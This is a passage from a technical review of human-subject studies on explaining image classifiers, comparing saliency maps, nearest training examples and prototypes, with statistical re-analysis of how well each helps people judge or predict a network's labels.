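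Participants preferred an interactive version of the explanations to a static one. When they moved the cursor over a heatmap or a prototype, the interactive version named the nearest bird part. This suggests that people struggle with a coloured region or a cropped patch partly because they don't know what they are looking at, which is rarely a problem with a whole photograph. But participants' ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly between the versions. The study didn't rank heatmaps, concepts and prototypes against each other, and it included no whole training images, so we can't tell from it which type people would have chosen.

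### Teaching people to read the maps

Lack of practice may also have put the maps at a disadvantage. In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, Zhang, Yang and Li (2023) measured how much instruction helps with LIME and Grad-CAM. Half of the 120 participants could ask questions about an explanation in a chat window. They thought a machine was answering, but a human expert wrote the replies. The other half read the material alone for 15 minutes.

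Everyone took the same test before and after either having a conversation or reading alone. The test used three image classifiers with ImageNet accuracies of 84.1%, 71.6% and 56.5%. All three predicted the same label for each of five photographs, and only their explanations differed. Participants had to choose the classifier that would be most accurate on new images, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Conversation raised participants' accuracy from 0.38 to 0.53 with LIME and from 0.82 to 0.92 with Grad-CAM. Among those who read alone, accuracy went from 0.37 to 0.40 with LIME and from 0.81 to 0.79 with Grad-CAM.

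*Conversational Explanations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) then replaced the expert with EMCEE, a chatbot made by training LLaVA-1.5, a model that takes both images and text, on artificial conversations about explanations. Of 60 new participants, a third talked to EMCEE, a third to the original LLaVA-1.5, and a third read alone. The study also added SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a method that sums gradients as a blank image gradually turns into the real one. The table gives accuracy on the classifier test before and after the conversation or reading.

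| Explanation | Reading alone | LLaVA-1.5 | EMCEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.80 → 0.84 | 0.76 → 0.84 | 0.80 → 0.92 |
| SHAP | 0.44 → 0.48 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.48 → 0.80 |
| LIME | 0.36 → 0.32 | 0.36 → 0.44 | 0.36 → 0.52 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.20 → 0.24 | 0.24 → 0.28 | 0.20 → 0.44 |

Averaged over the four methods, accuracy rose by 0.21 with EMCEE, 0.08 with LLaVA-1.5 and 0.02 with reading. EMCEE's gain is about one more correct answer out of five. The change over time differed between the groups, with $F(2,48)=5.44$ and $p=.007$. This result can be converted to partial eta squared, the share of variation due to an effect after setting aside the other effects:

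$$\eta_p^2=\frac{F\times df_1}{F\times df_1+df_2}=\frac{5.44\times 2}{5.44\times 2+48}\approx 0.18$$

This is conventionally a large effect, but the estimate is rough. Each entry in the table comes from about five people, so one different answer changes an entry by 0.04. The same conversion gives about 0.09 for the larger 2023 experiment. The gains agree more closely. LIME improved by 0.16 with EMCEE and 0.15 with the human expert, and Grad-CAM improved by 0.12 and 0.10.

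Instruction mattered less than the choice of method. Before any conversation, people scored about 0.8 with Grad-CAM and below chance with Integrated Gradients. Lay people can apparently use a Grad-CAM heatmap without instruction, at least in this test, so lack of instruction is a weak explanation for why Grad-CAM++ lost in 2020. It may have mattered more for SHAP, since accuracy rose from 0.48 to 0.80 after people talked to EMCEE.

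People still felt that they did not fully understand the explanations. In the 2023 experiment, participants initially rated their understanding of Grad-CAM at just over 4 out of 7. Of the 358 questions people asked the two chatbots, 168 were about the explanation on the screen, such as what SHAP's colours represent or whether Grad-CAM could be wrong. Spending more time with the material was no substitute for having these questions answered. In Zhang and colleagues' 2025 experiment, participants who read alone rated all four methods slightly less useful afterwards.

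The test cannot show whether people learned to spot a misleading map. In both experiments, the researchers chose photographs for which the more accurate classifier had the more sensible explanation, because they wanted to test the users rather than the explanations. A participant could do well by always choosing the map that best covered the animal. This rule would fail with a method that marks the animal whatever the network does. The conversations also increased trust in the explanations, and the test had no cases in which that trust would be misplaced.

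Neither experiment included training examples, because the researchers expected lay people to find the importance of input features more intuitive. The 2020 votes suggest the reverse for images. Teaching people to read heatmaps and then repeating the vote would show how much of the preference for examples comes from lack of instruction.

### An answer to a different question

A heatmap may also disappoint people because it doesn't answer their question. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?". It also distinguishes questions about one class from questions about a group, such as "Why dog?". Fur texture may separate a husky from a shih-tzu without explaining why the animal is a dog and not a cat. Standard Grad-CAM answers only "Why husky?", but viewers can't tell that from the picture.

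For the comparative question, Elisha and colleagues describe a version of Grad-CAM that uses the difference between two class scores. The weight of each feature map then becomes the difference between its weights for the two classes:

$$\alpha_k^{A,B}=\alpha_k^A-\alpha_k^B$$

Suppose the feature map for strings and frets has a weight of 0.50 for "electric guitar" and 0.45 for "acoustic guitar". The ordinary heatmap for "electric guitar" marks the fretboard strongly. The comparative version uses the difference, 0.05, so the fretboard nearly disappears because it supports both labels almost equally. This version also leaves out the ReLU, so it keeps the evidence for the other class that ordinary Grad-CAM removes.

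Elisha and colleagues tested maps on networks, not people, so their results don't show that this mismatch makes people less likely to choose a heatmap. The mismatch also applies to the examples, since three training photographs of huskies don't answer "Why not shih-tzu?" either. But the photographs do help with a simpler question viewers may have, which is whether the animal looks like others with that label.

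### Whether a truthful map can lose

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the model's output. If a network recognises aeroplanes by the sky around them, a map that marks the sky is faithful, and it shows the user that the network may fail on an aeroplane in a hangar. Many participants would probably still vote against that map because it reveals something strange, and would prefer one that marks the aeroplane, even though it would be false.

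Participants' votes can't show whether a map that looks wrong is inaccurate or accurately shows a network relying on strange features. Deletion tests can help distinguish the two. Researchers black out the pixels that a map ranks highest, in steps, and record how much confidence the network keeps in its label. A low score means that the map found pixels the network needed. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, a standard network, Elisha and colleagues report 14.73 for Grad-CAM, 18.45 for Integrated Gradients and 20.29 for SHAP. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, had a higher preference rate than SHAP in the 2020 image study, so people do not always prefer the less faithful map.

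Photographs with blacked-out pixels look unlike anything in the training set, so part of the fall in confidence may come from their strangeness. Elisha and colleagues repeated their tests with blur and noise instead of black pixels and found similar trends. This makes the ranking of the maps more credible, but it doesn't show that any of them fully explains the prediction.

### Randomising the network

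In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests that do not alter the photograph. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. In the first test, the researchers replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and measured how similar the map at each stage was to the original. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

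The plain gradient map and Grad-CAM passed the randomization test. Guided Backpropagation, which produces sharp pixel-level maps, failed because its maps changed little when the upper layers were randomized. Guided Grad-CAM takes its fine detail from those maps and also failed. Viewers may well find that detail convincing, but much of it would remain even if the layers that decide the label had learned nothing.

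Passing this test proves less than failing it. A pattern of dots generated from the network's weights would pass, because it would change completely when the weights changed, but it would explain nothing. Elisha and colleagues therefore list the test as a check of robustness, separately from measures of faithfulness.

Later researchers have questioned the failures too. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that some of them may result from the tasks Adebayo and colleagues used rather than from the methods. Binder and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, showed that uninformative maps can score well on the randomization test. They also found that features with large activations tend to keep contributing strongly to the output after the layers above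 them are randomized, so even an accurate map should stay partly the same. The test can give reason to doubt a method, but it is a poor way to rank methods.

### Testing the nearest examples

Hanawa and colleagues applied the same idea to training examples. They ranked the training items by their similarity to an input, first with the trained network and then with a randomised one, and compared the two rankings. A search by raw pixels must fail this test because it ignores the network and so gives the same ranking both times. In a second test, they counted how often the nearest example matched the predicted class. In a third, they merged several classes into one before training and checked whether the nearest example still came from the same original class as the input. The cosine between loss gradients did best across the three tests.

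Only the randomisation test checks whether the examples depend on what the network learned. The other two give higher scores to examples that a person would find sensible. Suppose a network trained with ships and aeroplanes merged into one class has learned nothing that separates them. The nearest match for a ship might then be an aeroplane. As with the map that marks the sky, the third test would count this example as a failure even though it accurately reflects what the network learned.

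### Why a close example need not be a cause

People may think a nearest training example is one the network learned its answer from. Jeyakumar and colleagues encourage this reading when they say that example-based methods capture "the underlying training data that contributed to the model's decision". But their own tool, ExMatchina, measures only similarity. If someone added a photograph of a ship to its set of candidates after training, and that photograph had the closest activations, ExMatchina would return it as the nearest example even though it could not have affected the network.

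Closeness and effect can also differ among real training items. Consider only the last layer of a network with two classes. It multiplies an item's activations $a$ by weights $w$ and turns the result into a probability $p$ that the item belongs to class 1. If the item's label is $y$ (1 or 0), the gradient of the loss with respect to $w$ is $(p-y)a$. Replacing $H$ in Koh and Liang's influence formula with the identity matrix gives the influence of a training item $z$ on a new image $x$:

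$$\mathcal{I}(z,x)=-(p_x-y_x)\,(p_z-y_z)\,(a_x\cdot a_z)$$

The middle factor is the network's remaining error on the training item, and the last factor is the similarity of the activations. If the network already fits the training item almost perfectly, the item's influence is close to zero, however similar its activations are.

Suppose all the activation vectors have length 1, and the network gives the new image a probability of 0.9 for its predicted class. The nearest training example has a similarity of 1 and a probability of 0.99, so the size of its influence is 0.1 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.001. Another example from the same class has a similarity of only 0.5, but its probability is also lower, at 0.6. The size of its influence is 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.02, twenty times as much. A search by activations would show the first example and might never show the second.

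The same formula helps explain why gradients did so well when Hanawa and colleagues counted matches with the predicted class. Two items from different classes have errors with opposite signs. If their activations are positive, as they often are after a ReLU, their gradients point in opposing directions, so the search treats them as far apart. The formula itself therefore favours examples from the predicted class.

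This calculation leaves out the earlier layers and describes only the end of training. The nearest example may have had more effect at the start, before the network fitted it. Retraining the network without the example would measure its effect more directly, but near-duplicates can hide that effect. If the training set contains ten almost identical images of ships, removing one may not change the prediction, even though removing all ten would.

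Nearest examples show which items the network represents in similar ways. To find out what a match depends on in the aeroplane case, one could edit the aeroplane out of the photograph and run the search again. If the search returned the same training images, the match would depend mainly on the sky.

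## Using explanations to judge whether the classifier is right

The votes in the 2020 study don't measure whether an explanation helps people catch a classifier's mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues tested this in 2021 by asking people whether a network's labels were right. On everyday photographs, people shown nearest training examples judged the labels a little more accurately than people shown heatmaps. On dog breeds, people shown nearest examples did worse than people given no explanation, because they accepted too many wrong labels. Accepting a model's wrong predictions is called over-reliance, and later studies by some of the same researchers tried to reduce it.

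### What each group saw

The classifier was ResNet-34, a standard network that labels 73.31% of ImageNet photographs correctly. The researchers recruited lay people through Prolific, a website for paid studies. They kept 161 participants for ImageNet and 159 for Stanford Dogs, a set of photographs of 120 dog breeds that are also ImageNet classes.

Each participant stayed in one of five groups and saw the photograph and the network's confidence when judging each label. The first group saw nothing else. The second also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, and the third saw a map from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that keeps the class score highest. The fourth saw a heatmap from PoolNet, a separate network that finds the most eye-catching object in a picture without using the classifier. The fifth saw the three nearest training images from the predicted class.

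The researchers dropped the plain gradient map, Integrated Gradients and SHAP because users in a pilot study found them too noisy, and they searched for neighbours at the layer that had worked best with those users. In the main study, participants answered five practice questions with feedback, then 40 more, of which 10 were attention checks with clear answers. The researchers kept only participants who got all 10 checks right on ImageNet, or at least 8 on dogs.

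Before each question, every group read a short definition of the predicted label and saw three random training images of that class. This was sensible because few people know what a lorikeet looks like, but it meant that nobody judged a label without seeing examples. The study therefore compares the effect of adding nearest examples to random ones with the effect of adding heatmaps to them. The fifth group could also look at photographs while deciding, whereas the others had to remember theirs. Some of its advantage may come from seeing six pictures instead of three. Testing a group with three extra random images would have shown how much.

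### Accuracy when most labels are wrong

For each dataset, the researchers used 150 photographs that the network labelled correctly, 150 that it labelled wrongly, and 150 adversarial images. An adversarial image is a photograph with pixel changes, usually hard to notice, that make the network give a wrong label. The table shows the average accuracy per person across all three kinds of image, with the standard deviation between people.

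| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.44 ± 8.25% | 61.71 ± 11.39% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58 ± 8.11% | 60.56 ± 9.27% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.85 ± 6.88% | 56.67 ± 10.57% |
| Salient-object heatmap | 72.06 ± 7.63% | 61.67 ± 10.87% |
| Three nearest examples | 76.08 ± 5.86% | 57.20 ± 10.58% |

On ImageNet, people shown nearest examples did significantly better than people shown Grad-CAM or the salient-object heatmap (p < 0.035). Nguyen and colleagues do not list the nearest-example group's lead over the confidence-only group as significant. A t-test on the published averages gives a t-statistic of about 2.0 for that lead and about the same for the lead over Grad-CAM, so both results are borderline. The five groups form ten pairs, so a strict correction for multiple comparisons would require p < 0.005.

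On dog images, people shown nearest examples or Extremal Perturbation did significantly worse than people shown the classifier's confidence alone or the salient-object heatmap (p < 0.024). No other difference was significant, so Grad-CAM's 3.4-point lead over nearest examples may be due to chance.

These averages favor participants who tended to reject the network's labels. The network was wrong on two-thirds of the images, so a person who rejected every label would have scored 66.7%, more than any of the dog groups. Participants didn't know this proportion and had no reason to expect so many mistakes. Separating the correct labels from the wrong ones is more informative, and the next table does this for the unaltered photographs.

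| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet: right labels accepted | ImageNet: wrong labels rejected | Dogs: right labels accepted | Dogs: wrong labels rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 85.62% | 60.80% | 75.14% | 41.71% |
| Grad-CAM | 89.14% | 59.38% | 77.85% | 39.47% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 86.67% | 60.31% | 79.03% | 32.48% |
| Salient-object heatmap | 83.77% | 60.42% | 71.17% | 46.18% |
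| Three nearest examples | 89.28% | 63.33% | 79.56% | 33.01% |

On ImageNet, people shown nearest examples accepted more right labels and rejected more wrong ones than people shown only the classifier's confidence, so the examples seem to have helped them tell the two apart. On dog images, they accepted more of both. The confidence-only group accepted 75% of right dog labels and 58% of wrong ones, a gap of 17 points. The gap was 13 points with nearest examples and no more than about 17 in any group, so the explanations for dog images mostly changed how readily people accepted labels, whether right or wrong.

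The examples helped most on ImageNet when the network was wrong and had low confidence. People with examples rejected 88.60% of the wrong labels in these cases, compared with 78.64% for the confidence-only group. If the network had mislabelled a chameleon as a stick insect, for instance, the nearest training images of stick insects looked nothing like the photograph. Examples also helped when the network was right but had low confidence, as with a partly hidden African hunting dog that people recognised from clearer pictures of the same animal.

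At medium confidence, people were more accurate with Grad-CAM than with the examples (75.24% against 71.11%). But the researchers found that about 63% of the images that people with examples misjudged in this range had debatable ImageNet labels, so some of these people were probably right. For one image, the network's label was the spider and the official label was its web.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the poor results on dogs to people not knowing the breeds. In the confidence-only group, people said they knew the class on about 80% of the ImageNet questions and 42% of the dog questions. But they were hardly more accurate on the breeds they claimed to know (61.88%) than on the others (61.59%). Either people overestimated what they knew, or knowing a breed does not help much in telling it from a nearly identical one.

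### The same answers on a realistic mix of images

The network was right less often in this test than it would be in use, so Nguyen and colleagues estimated how accurate people would be on the original datasets. They weighted people's accuracy on each kind of unaltered photograph by how common that kind is. For comparison, they used an automatic rule that accepts a label if the network's confidence is above a fixed threshold. With the best threshold, the rule was 80.79% accurate on ImageNet and 81.14% on dogs.

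On ImageNet, people who saw only the classifier's confidence reached 84.79% accuracy, and the best heatmap group reached 88.77%. The researchers report that nearest examples added about 4 points over confidence alone, roughly as much as the best heatmap. The lead that examples had over heatmaps on the test set therefore largely disappears on realistic images.

On dogs, people shown nearest examples had one of the lowest scores on the test set but the highest estimated accuracy on the original dataset, 82.88%. Those shown confidence alone and those shown heatmaps did worse than the threshold rule.

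Nobody had changed an answer. If the network is right on a share $q$ of the photographs, and people accept a share $a$ of its right labels and reject a share $r$ of its wrong ones, their accuracy is

$$qa+(1-q)r$$

On dogs, nearest examples raised $a$ by 4.4 points compared with confidence alone and lowered $r$ by 8.7, so they help only if $q$ is above 8.7/(4.4 + 8.7), or about 66%. The network labels roughly 77% of these dog photographs correctly. The weighting also favours the examples because the network labels 71% of the dog photographs correctly with high confidence, and people with examples accepted 97.46% of those labels, compared with 86.67% for people with confidence alone.

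These estimates are rough because each group gave only about a hundred answers on the most common kind of dog photograph. The significance tests also cover only accuracy on the test set, not the reweighted figures. Still, a claim that examples help or hurt on dogs means little unless we also know how often the network is wrong.

### Images altered to fool the network

The correct response to an adversarial image is always to reject the classifier's label. People did so for 75.07% of the adversarial ImageNet images when shown nearest examples, about 4 percentage points more than when shown only the classifier's confidence. The image mislabelled as a lorikeet was an adversarially altered photograph of a bee-eater. A heatmap on the bird's body looks reasonable for either label, but the training images of lorikeets show a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacks.

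People shown only the classifier's confidence did best on adversarial dog photographs. The averages above imply that they rejected about 68% of the labels, compared with about 59% for people shown nearest examples. The classifier often gave the altered photographs the label of a very similar breed. It labeled a collie a Shetland sheepdog, for example, and the nearest Shetland sheepdogs looked enough like the collie to make the label believable.

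### A heatmap made without the classifier

The salient-object heatmap was a useful control because it contains no information about how ResNet-34 reached its label. If people judge labels better with Grad-CAM because it shows them the network's reasons, they should do worse with the salient-object heatmap. On ImageNet, the study found no significant difference between the two. On dogs, people with the salient-object heatmap did significantly better than people with Extremal Perturbation.

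PoolNet's salient-object heatmaps may have helped people judge dog labels because the maps were bad. They marked the whole dog or an irrelevant part of the picture, and Nguyen and colleagues suspect that people rejected labels because the map looked poor. People with these heatmaps rejected 37.34% of labels on unaltered dog photographs, the most of any group, and half of those labels were wrong. Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation often marked the dog's face, which made wrong labels more convincing.

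So an explanation can improve decisions without being faithful to the classifier, by making people look harder at the photograph or become more suspicious of the label. Similarly, the nearest examples may have helped on ImageNet mainly by showing people what a class such as lorikeet looks like, which an illustrated encyclopaedia might have done equally well.

Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether standard heatmap scores predict how useful the heatmaps are to people. These scores compare the map with a hand-drawn box around the object. A map passes the pointing game if its brightest point falls inside the box. Intersection over union is the area that the map and the box share, divided by the total area they cover. In weakly supervised localisation, a map is correct if this ratio exceeds one half.

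For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations with people's accuracy were 0.21, 0.22 and 0.15. For Grad-CAM on dogs, and for Extremal Perturbation on both datasets, they were between −0.12 and 0.07. The highest correlation, 0.22, accounts for about 5% of the variation in accuracy between images.

The true relationship may be somewhat stronger, because only about two people in each group saw each image. Accuracy for each image was therefore usually 0%, 50% or 100%, and such noise weakens correlations. The analysis also covered only photographs that the network had labelled correctly. It shows that a well-placed map did little to persuade people that a label was right, but it did not test whether a badly placed map warns them that a label is wrong.

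### Eleven machine-learning researchers

The lay participants may not have known how to read the explanations, so Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test with 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. Five used Grad-CAM and got 102 of 150 answers right (68.00%). Six used nearest examples and got 138 of 180 right (76.67%). Nguyen and colleagues call nearest examples "far more effective" based on this comparison.

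The numbers are too small for that. If every answer is treated as independent, the standard test for two proportions uses the overall accuracy of 240/330, or 0.727:

$$z=\frac{0.767-0.680}{\sqrt{0.727\times0.273\times\left(\frac{1}{150}+\frac{1}{180}\right)}}\approx1.76$$

This corresponds to a p value of about 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The answers are also not independent, since each person gave 30 of them. A t-test on the 11 people's scores gives a p value of about 0.09. The researchers recruited each group for its familiarity with the method it would use, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

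The result points in the same direction as the lay study. Expertise made no obvious difference. Experts with nearest examples scored about the same as lay people (76.08%), and experts with Grad-CAM scored slightly lower than lay people (72.58%).

### Why examples from one class invite acceptance

The search covers only the predicted class, so even a wrong label comes with the most similar pictures of that class. If the network labels an Eskimo dog a malamute, viewers see the three training pictures of malamutes that look most like it. The more malamutes the training set contains, the closer the best match is likely to be.

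To judge the label "malamute", a viewer needs to know whether another breed matches the photograph better. Suppose the nearest malamute is at a distance of 3 from the photograph and the nearest Eskimo dog is at a distance of 2. The Eskimo dog is evidence against the label, but the display shows only the malamute. On ImageNet this often does no harm, because viewers already know what the alternatives look like, but few people can picture both of these breeds.

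ResNet-34 did not use the examples to reach its label, which might explain the problem. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) tested classifiers that do use examples this way. The simplest, kNN, finds the 20 training images whose activations are closest to the input's and outputs the most common label among them. Participants saw up to five of the images with that label, all of which had contributed to the classifier's decision, but none of the images from other classes.

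The study had 709 participants, about 60 for each of six displays on each of two datasets, ImageNet and CUB. CUB contains photographs of 200 bird species. Half of the labels were right. On CUB, people who saw kNN's examples rejected 33.22% of the wrong labels, while people who saw a ResNet-50's labels without an explanation rejected 41.22%. Seeing the examples that had determined the label therefore didn't protect people from over-reliance.

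Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen also built two classifiers that compare parts of images. Each takes the 50 nearest training images, divides each photograph into a grid of 49 patches, and re-ranks the images by their five best-matching pairs of patches. The display shows boxes around the matched patches. kNN labelled one photograph of an ibex against a cloudy blue sky "parachute" because the sky resembled the sky in parachute pictures. CHM-Corr, one of the patch-based classifiers, matched mostly parts of the animal and labelled the photograph correctly.

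People who saw CHM-Corr's boxes rejected 53.45% of wrong bird labels. Their overall accuracy was 69.72%, compared with 65.72% for people who saw the same kind of display without the boxes. The figures for the other classifier, EMD-Corr, were 67.64% and 64.12%. Both differences were significant. The researchers suggest that people became more doubtful when a box fell on background, and that the patch-based search also returned more varied pictures. That variety can't explain the benefit of the boxes themselves, since hiding the boxes left the pictures unchanged.

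On ImageNet, the boxes made no significant difference, and people without any explanation did best, at 81.56% compared with 75.76% for kNN. Nearest examples had helped on ImageNet in the 2021 study, where every group judged the labels of the same network. Here, each classifier's users saw different photographs and mistakes, so the results may differ because ResNet-50's mistakes were easier to spot.

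The researchers also tried letting the classifier decide the cases it was most confident about and leaving the rest to people. On ImageNet, this raised accuracy by about 2 points on average over the classifier alone, and the highest score, 88.63%, came from the ResNet-50 without explanations. On birds, the average gain was 0.02 points.

### Showing examples from several classes

If the trouble is that viewers can't see the alternative classes, the obvious remedy is to show examples of them. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, did this with "probable-class nearest neighbours", the closest training images from each of the network's most probable classes. They asked 60 lay volunteers from their institution to judge whether the network's labels for CUB bird images were right. Thirty-three volunteers saw the five nearest images from the predicted class, and 27 saw one image from each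 of the five most probable classes.

The table sets this study beside the earlier one on birds. The 96.3% for kNN follows from the published overall accuracy and rejection rate.

| Study | Display | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen | No explanation | 89.9% | 41.2% | 65.5% |
| | kNN examples, predicted class | 96.3% | 33.2% | 64.8% |
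| | CHM-Corr examples with boxes | 86.0% | 53.5% | 69.7% |
| Nguyen, Chen and colleagues | Five examples, predicted class | 91.0% | 22.3% | 54.6% |
| | One example from each of five classes | 79.8% | 49.3% | 64.6% |

People who saw examples from several classes rejected more than twice as many wrong labels as people who saw examples from only one. They also rejected more right labels, but they were better at telling right from wrong. People accepted right labels 29 percentage points more often than wrong ones when they saw examples from five classes, compared with 13 points when they saw examples from one.

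The published gain of 10 points is slightly too large because the first group was especially poor at judging wrong labels and, by chance, was shown a larger share of them (53%, compared with half for the second group). If both groups had judged equal numbers of right and wrong labels, their accuracies would have been 56.6% and 64.5%, a gain of about 8 points.

How much this helps in practice depends on how often the classifier is wrong. The classifier in this study labels 88.59% of the bird photographs correctly. If people saw correct and incorrect labels in that proportion and accepted each at the same rate as in the study, they would be right 83.1% of the time with examples from one class and 76.3% with examples from five. They would be right 88.6% of the time if they accepted every label.

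Per 100 photographs, people who saw five classes would catch about 3 more mistakes and wrongly reject about 10 more correct labels. This is worthwhile if accepting a wrong label is more than about three times as bad as rejecting a correct one, which may well be true of a cancer diagnosis but probably not of a birdwatching app. These figures are only a guide, because people might become less suspicious once they noticed how rarely the classifier was wrong.

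Nguyen, Chen and colleagues incorrectly cite the 2022 study as showing that people who saw same-class examples accepted wrong bird labels 81.5% of the time. Those people accepted 81.5% of all labels, right and wrong, and 66.8% of the wrong ones, which is still high. The three studies share a senior researcher and a very similar procedure, so their agreement about over-reliance is weaker evidence than three independent replications would be.

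### Heatmaps and prototypes without a class label

In the studies above, participants could often judge the label from what they knew about the object. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) hid the class labels so that people would have to use the explanation. Its 19 studies on Mechanical Turk had 50 participants each. They tested Grad-CAM, BagNet, and two networks that classify by prototypes, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. BagNet adds up evidence from small image regions and shows it as a heatmap. ProtoTree makes a series of yes-or-no decisions about whether a prototype is present.

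With these two networks, participants saw small patches, rather than whole training images, matched with regions of the new photograph. HIVE therefore provides little evidence about whether nearest training examples would have done better than Grad-CAM.

In the first task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said whether they thought it was correct and how confident they were. On birds, they believed 72.4% of right predictions and 67.2% of wrong ones with Grad-CAM, 73.2% and 53.6% with ProtoPNet, 75.6% and 57.6% with BagNet, and 66.0% and 62.8% with ProtoTree. Kim and colleagues attribute the belief in wrong predictions to confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for support for what they have been told. But every participant saw an explanation, so we can't tell the effect of the explanations from a general habit of agreeing with the computer.

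Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of question to test EPIC, a method that adds prototypes to an already trained network. EPIC explains a prediction by the internal channels that contributed most to it, and represents each channel by the training images that activate it most strongly. For each dataset, 60 people answered 20 questions. On ImageNet, they believed 63.7% of right predictions and 55.3% of wrong ones. On birds, they believed wrong predictions more often than right ones (70.6% compared with 61.1%).

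Borycki and colleagues list these results beside figures for Grad-CAM and ProtoPNet that seem to come from HIVE, since they match its figures to the decimal. Those figures came from different participants on a different platform, so the table doesn't show how EPIC compares with either method. In a second study, participants saw explanations for two classes and were asked which one the network had chosen. They were right 56.8% of the time on ImageNet and 55% on birds, compared with 50% for guessing.

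HIVE's main task was harder to pass by simply agreeing with the classifier. Participants saw four unlabelled predictions for one photograph, each with its explanation, and had to choose the correct one. When the network's top prediction for a bird was right, people chose it 71.2% of the time with Grad-CAM, 54.5% with ProtoPNet, 45.6% with BagNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree. Guessing would give 25%. When the top prediction was wrong, they found the correct class only 26.4% of the time with Grad-CAM and 32.0% with BagNet. The heatmaps therefore helped least when the network was wrong, which is when people most need help. As in the 2021 study, scores for how well Grad-CAM located the object were almost unrelated to people's answers.

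The way HIVE presented the prototype methods may have hurt their results. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes HIVE for sorting the prototypes by class and hiding their activation values, although many of these networks use all the prototypes and their activations to reach a label. It also argues that fine-grained ratings of vague ideas such as similarity are unreliable. Kim and colleagues had simplified the displays because pilot participants found the full versions overwhelming. ProtoPNet uses ten prototypes per bird species, each with its own heatmap, score and weight, so a more accurate display might have been harder to use.

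Participants in HIVE still wanted explanations. Kim and colleagues asked them how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they would use it instead. The average answer was 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points for high-risk ones such as self-driving cars. Participants rated their understanding of the method at 3.8 out of 5 after the task, and lowered this to 3.5 after seeing their scores.

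## Using explanations to predict what the classifier will do

In forward simulation, a participant might see a photograph of a barn and predict whether the network will label it "barn" or "flagpole". This prediction can be right or wrong, unlike a vote for the better explanation. To predict that the network will wrongly label the photograph "flagpole", a person needs some idea of how this network works.

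Saliency maps have helped people predict some of a network's mistakes, mostly when it relied on the wrong part of the image. Folke, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, gave maps to one group and training examples to another, and the maps helped more. But their examples were not nearest neighbours, and the other studies here mostly tested the effect of adding maps to examples.

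### Passing the test by guessing the true label

People can predict a network's labels well without understanding the network, because networks are usually right. Someone who recognised every ImageNet object and assumed that the ResNet-34 in Nguyen and colleagues' 2021 study did too would correctly predict about 73% of its labels.

Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, found that people tend to expect a classifier to agree with them. Participants saw a photograph and two category names, and predicted which one a ResNet-50 had chosen. They got no feedback, and the network was wrong on two-thirds of the photographs. The 76 people who saw no explanation correctly predicted the network's choice 85.3% of the time when it was right, but only 32.5% of the time when it was wrong. Someone who always knew the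 true label and expected the network to choose it would have scored 100% and 0%.

Another 66 people also saw two training images from each category, with saliency maps for all the photographs. They predicted 44.0% of the network's wrong labels and 78.9% of its right ones. Their overall accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 49.8% without explanations. The explanations made people expect more mistakes, including some that the network had not made. They raised accuracy by 11.4 percentage points on wrong labels and lowered it by 6.4 on right ones, so they would improve overall accuracy only if the network were right less than about 64% of the time (11.4/(11.4 + 6.4)).

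To prevent participants from scoring well by guessing the true label, researchers can make half of the network's predictions wrong. In a test with two possible answers, this strategy then scores 50%, the same as chance. Researchers can also choose objects that participants don't recognise.

Participants have another shortcut if they can see the explanation during the test. If it shows the three nearest training images from the predicted class, a participant who sees three lorikeets can predict "lorikeet" without learning anything about the network. A Grad-CAM map can also reveal the answer if it marks only the cat in a photograph of a cat and a dog. Hiding the explanation during the test prevents this, but participants then have to learn something from earlier cases that they can apply to new ones.

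### Maps added to near neighbours

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. They paid a 50 pence bonus for each correct prediction. With each photograph, everyone saw 12 similar training images, which the researchers chose by the cosine distance between activations in the network's second-to-last layer. The network had correctly detected the animal in six of these images, missed it in three and detected an animal that wasn't there in three.

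Half of the participants also saw saliency maps for the 12 training images, but not for the photograph they had to judge. The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards from the network's output, dividing the score among the parts of each layer that contributed to it. The researchers had also tried LIME in pilot studies, but most pilot participants preferred LRP because it marked contours instead of patches.

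People with saliency maps predicted 60.7% of the outcomes correctly, compared with 55.1% for people without them (p = 0.045). This is about 0.8 more correct predictions out of 14. Half of each group also saw bar charts of the network's scores, which made no significant difference.

The 14 test photographs included six correct detections, four misses and four false detections. A person who assumed that the network was always right would have scored 6/14, or 43%. Someone who answered "yes, it will detect the animal" every time would have scored 10/14, or 71%, better than either group. The test included no photographs in which the network correctly detected nothing, but participants didn't know this.

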